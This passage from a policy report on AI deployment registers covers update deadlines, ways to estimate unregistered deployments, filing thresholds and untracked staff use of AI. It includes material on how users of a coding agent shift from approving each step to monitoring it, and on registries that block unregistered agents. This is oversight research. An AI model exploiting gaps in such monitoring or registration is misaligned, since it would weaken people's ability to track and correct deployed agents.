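Nobody in this office has lied. The July change is the most dangerous because some applications now wait unread, but the staff would see it as a way to cope with the holidays and wouldn't think of the register.

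Human oversight can also weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%, so they may have moved from approving steps to watching for trouble. That works for programmers because they can run the code to see if it is right, but a caseworker has no such quick test of a ranking. A register entry could include a figure that helps track oversight, such as the share of files that caseworkers opened last quarter.

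The deadline for updates matters as much as the list of changes that require one. If something relevant changes every three months and officials review the entry once a year, the entry will be wrong for nine months of the year. If they have 30 days to update it after each change, it will be wrong for up to four months of the year. This is a good reason to require notice of wider permissions and newly affected groups before those changes take effect.

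Software can do part of the work. Elsayed and Jones propose automatically generating each agent's record, including its permissions, from the platform it runs on. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a prototype company registry, built on Amazon's cloud, that links each version of an agent to the previous one and records the date of its last test. Testing an agent about four times a month costs roughly $2.10 per month, so the logistics firm could cover its 12 kinds of agent for about $300 a year. Tools like these would have caught the changes in March and May but missed the one in July, which happened only in the caseworkers' routine.

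### Finding the entries that are missing

To work out coverage, a regulator needs to know how many deployments exist. It can get all or part of that count in at least six ways.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses | Cost to privacy | A real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' customer lists | Who bought a product | Its purpose; systems built in-house or on open models | Low for individuals, but suppliers guard these lists | Epic could count the users of both versions of its sepsis tool |
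| Model providers' usage data | Types of task, and signs of human supervision | Other providers' models; what the customer does with the output | High if linked to named customers | Anthropic's study of nearly a million agent actions |
| Procurement records | Paid contracts | Free tools; AI features added later; actual use | Low | California could not tell from contracts whether agencies used a product |
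| Audits that survey staff | Systems in use, including home-made ones | Uses that staff hide or don't recognise as AI | Moderate | Dutch auditors found 433 systems, 5% of them registered |
| Complaints and incident reports | Deployments that have already gone wrong | Harm that nobody notices | Low, if regulators protect the reports | New York City received two complaints in two years |
| Refusing access to the unregistered | Agents that need something from outsiders | Systems that work only inside an organisation | High if every transaction needs a name | Trial registrations jumped when journals set their deadline |

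Usage data is the newest of these. For the same study, Anthropic's researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public interface, and had Claude classify each one. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. A human seemed to be involved in 73%, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Some of the smaller groups would matter to a regulator, including agents that fetched patients' medical records and agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit.

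The researchers say they had no reliable way to link separate requests into one piece of work, so they could not count agents, let alone deployments. They could not tell whether the trades were real, and suspected many of the riskiest actions were security tests. A person might also check the output later without Anthropic seeing it. To protect privacy, the researchers dropped any group of actions that came from only a few customers, so a rare use such as one city's benefits ranking would not appear.

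An AI provider could help a regulator estimate how many organisations are missing from the register without handing over its customers' names. The regulator could give the provider the list of registered organisations and ask how many of its business accounts seem to have a given use, and how many of those are on the list. If 500 accounts seemed to screen job applicants and 60 of them were on the list (invented figures), about 12% of the provider's customers with that use would be registered. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish quarterly "model deployment cards" with statistics on how customers use their models and on misuse. These would give a regulator a rough idea of how many deployments there are, but not of which organisations are missing.

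Two partial lists can also produce an estimate of the whole, by a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a city has 30 registered deployments, and a search of its procurement records finds 20, of which 15 are already in the register. Then

estimated total = 30 × 20 ÷ 15 = 40,

so coverage is about 75%. The method assumes that being on one list does not make a system more likely to be on the other. In practice an expensive system that the city bought through a formal tender is likely to be on both lists, and a free chatbot on neither, so the true coverage would be lower than the estimate.

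Audits are the most reliable method, and a regulator can audit a random sample of organisations. If inspectors found 100 deployments in the sample and 40 were registered, the share registered overall would probably be between 30% and 50%, or a somewhat wider range because an organisation tends to register all its systems or none. Assuming 20 hours per visit, which is an invented figure, 50 visits would cost €40,000 in staff time at the Commission's rate.

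An audit helps only if somebody acts on it. New York City began listing its agencies' algorithmic tools in 2019, and the state comptroller's office audited the city's AI oversight in 2023. The comptroller's follow-up report found progress but still no complete inventory of the tools agencies use, according to City & State (2026).

The city has done more about complaints, at least on paper. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency that enforces the city's hiring law told the comptroller it would improve how it handles complaints and, where appropriate, interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. Hoodline (2026) reports on a city council bill for an office with an online complaint portal. A portal would stop complaints from getting lost, but few rejected applicants would know to complain. Demonstrations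 look more promising, because inspectors can ask for one without waiting for a complaint.

Incident reports work better where another law requires organisations to report them. The Dutch data protection authority has seen more reports of data breaches involving staff use of chatbots, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches*. Westhoeve's *AI in the Workplace* (2026) describes one from Eindhoven, whose employees had put personal data into public AI tools. These reports are useful leads, but they can't provide a total because they leave out careful users and undiscovered mistakes.

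Refusing access to unregistered agents reveals missing entries and gives people a reason to file. In the Amazon-based prototype, agents can find only other agents that the registry has approved and published, so they cannot give work to an unregistered one. Hadfield and colleagues want something similar between companies, with stricter checks for riskier acts such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or making biological materials. An agent would carry a code that, like a licence plate, means little by itself but lets a registry trace the person responsible. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive details and release them only through a legal process.

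Their design makes checking the code optional, so a bank that wanted the business could skip the check. An operator with something to hide could also move to places that don't ask for the code, which is a worry they raise about cryptocurrency. Refusing service would not affect the benefits office, because its ranking system never needs anything from an outsider.

For most organisations, a regulator would need random audits to estimate what share of deployments is registered, and supplier lists or usage totals to decide where to look for missing entries.

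### Everyone, or only above a threshold?

A 1995 EU directive set a general duty to notify the authorities about personal data processing, but its replacement, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), abolished that duty. The regulation's preamble, reproduced by GDPR.eu, calls such notifications "indiscriminate", says their costs did not always bring better protection, and favours procedures aimed at high-risk processing. The European Commission's *Personal data protection* counts the end of notification among the reform's savings but gives no figure.

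AI is becoming part of running almost any office, as data processing had by the 1990s. If everyone who used a spelling checker had to register, many people would each spend an hour doing so, and the benefits systems would be hard to find among the minor tools, which already make up more than half of the Dutch register.

It seems better to require an entry if a deployment meets either of two tests, for instance having a listed purpose or the power to spend more than €10,000 a day. The EU's list of purposes covers the benefits office but leaves out the purchasing agent. A threshold on permissions would cover the agent but might leave out the benefits system, which only ranks files. With both tests, the purchasing agent would have to register because its limit is €20,000, but the school's homework tutor would not. The size of the organisation is a poor guide, since a three-person clinic can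 put patients at risk.

Another possible threshold is whether an agent takes irreversible actions. Anthropic's 0.8% figure is a share of actions, so the share of agents that would cross this threshold could be much higher. If every agent took 124 harmless steps, such as reading prices and comparing suppliers, and then made one payment it could not undo, only 0.8% of actions would be irreversible, but every agent would cross the threshold.

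Any threshold gives organisations a reason to stay just below it. A partial remedy is to require filing only above the threshold but have every organisation keep its own list of AI uses, with a line explaining each decision not to register. The GDPR similarly requires many organisations to keep internal records of their data processing, which regulators can ask to see. Inspectors could use the AI lists to draw samples and to check decisions not to register as well as registered entries.

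### AI that staff use without telling anyone

An internal list can only include the AI uses an organisation knows about, and a large department may know little about how its staff use AI. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by OVIC, the privacy regulator of the Australian state of Victoria, describes a worker who used ChatGPT to help draft a court report about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. The draft contained errors that understated the danger to the child. A legal officer noticed signs of ChatGPT use before a later hearing, and the errors did not change the outcome of the case.

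The department then reviewed a year of cases from the worker's unit and found 100 with signs that staff might have used ChatGPT. In the second half of 2023, nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had opened the ChatGPT website. Neither figure proves that ChatGPT was used on a case. But the regulator found that the department knew almost nothing about how staff used such tools, so even an honest return from its head office would have left all of this out.

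OVIC ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff and to keep scanning for new ones. A block protects the children's data better than a register entry would, but it may also push the remaining use onto private phones, where the department has even less chance of counting it.

Dutch municipalities have the same problem. NL Times' *Over half of municipal workers are using AI* (2025) reports that 55% of their employees used AI tools at work without formal guidelines or support. Earlier that year, *Uitvoeringsanalyse Digital Decade AI-verordening* (2025), from VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities, advised them to start by identifying which AI systems they use.

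Agents that employees build for themselves are even harder to track. Elsayed and Jones explain that such an agent usually works with its creator's access rights. If a nurse who is allowed to read patient records builds an agent and shares it, a colleague who is not allowed to read those records can do so through the agent. Sharing an agent should therefore count as a change that reopens its registry entry, although the nurse is unlikely to know that the entry exists.

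One register entry for a general assistant, listing the uses the organisation allows, would cover every employee who asks it to shorten an email. The organisation should file a separate entry once staff routinely use the tool in decisions about people. By that test, the unit in Victoria may have had a deployment that no manager had decided on.

A small firm has no IT department to search its network, but it can ask its staff, anonymously if necessary, and look through its subscriptions and expense claims. For a dozen people this might take an afternoon. If each discovery means a fine for late filing, the owner will be less willing to look, and a firm that searches carefully will be worse off than a competitor that never does. A grace period of perhaps 60 days for any use that an organisation finds and reports itself would remove most of the owner's fear of looking.
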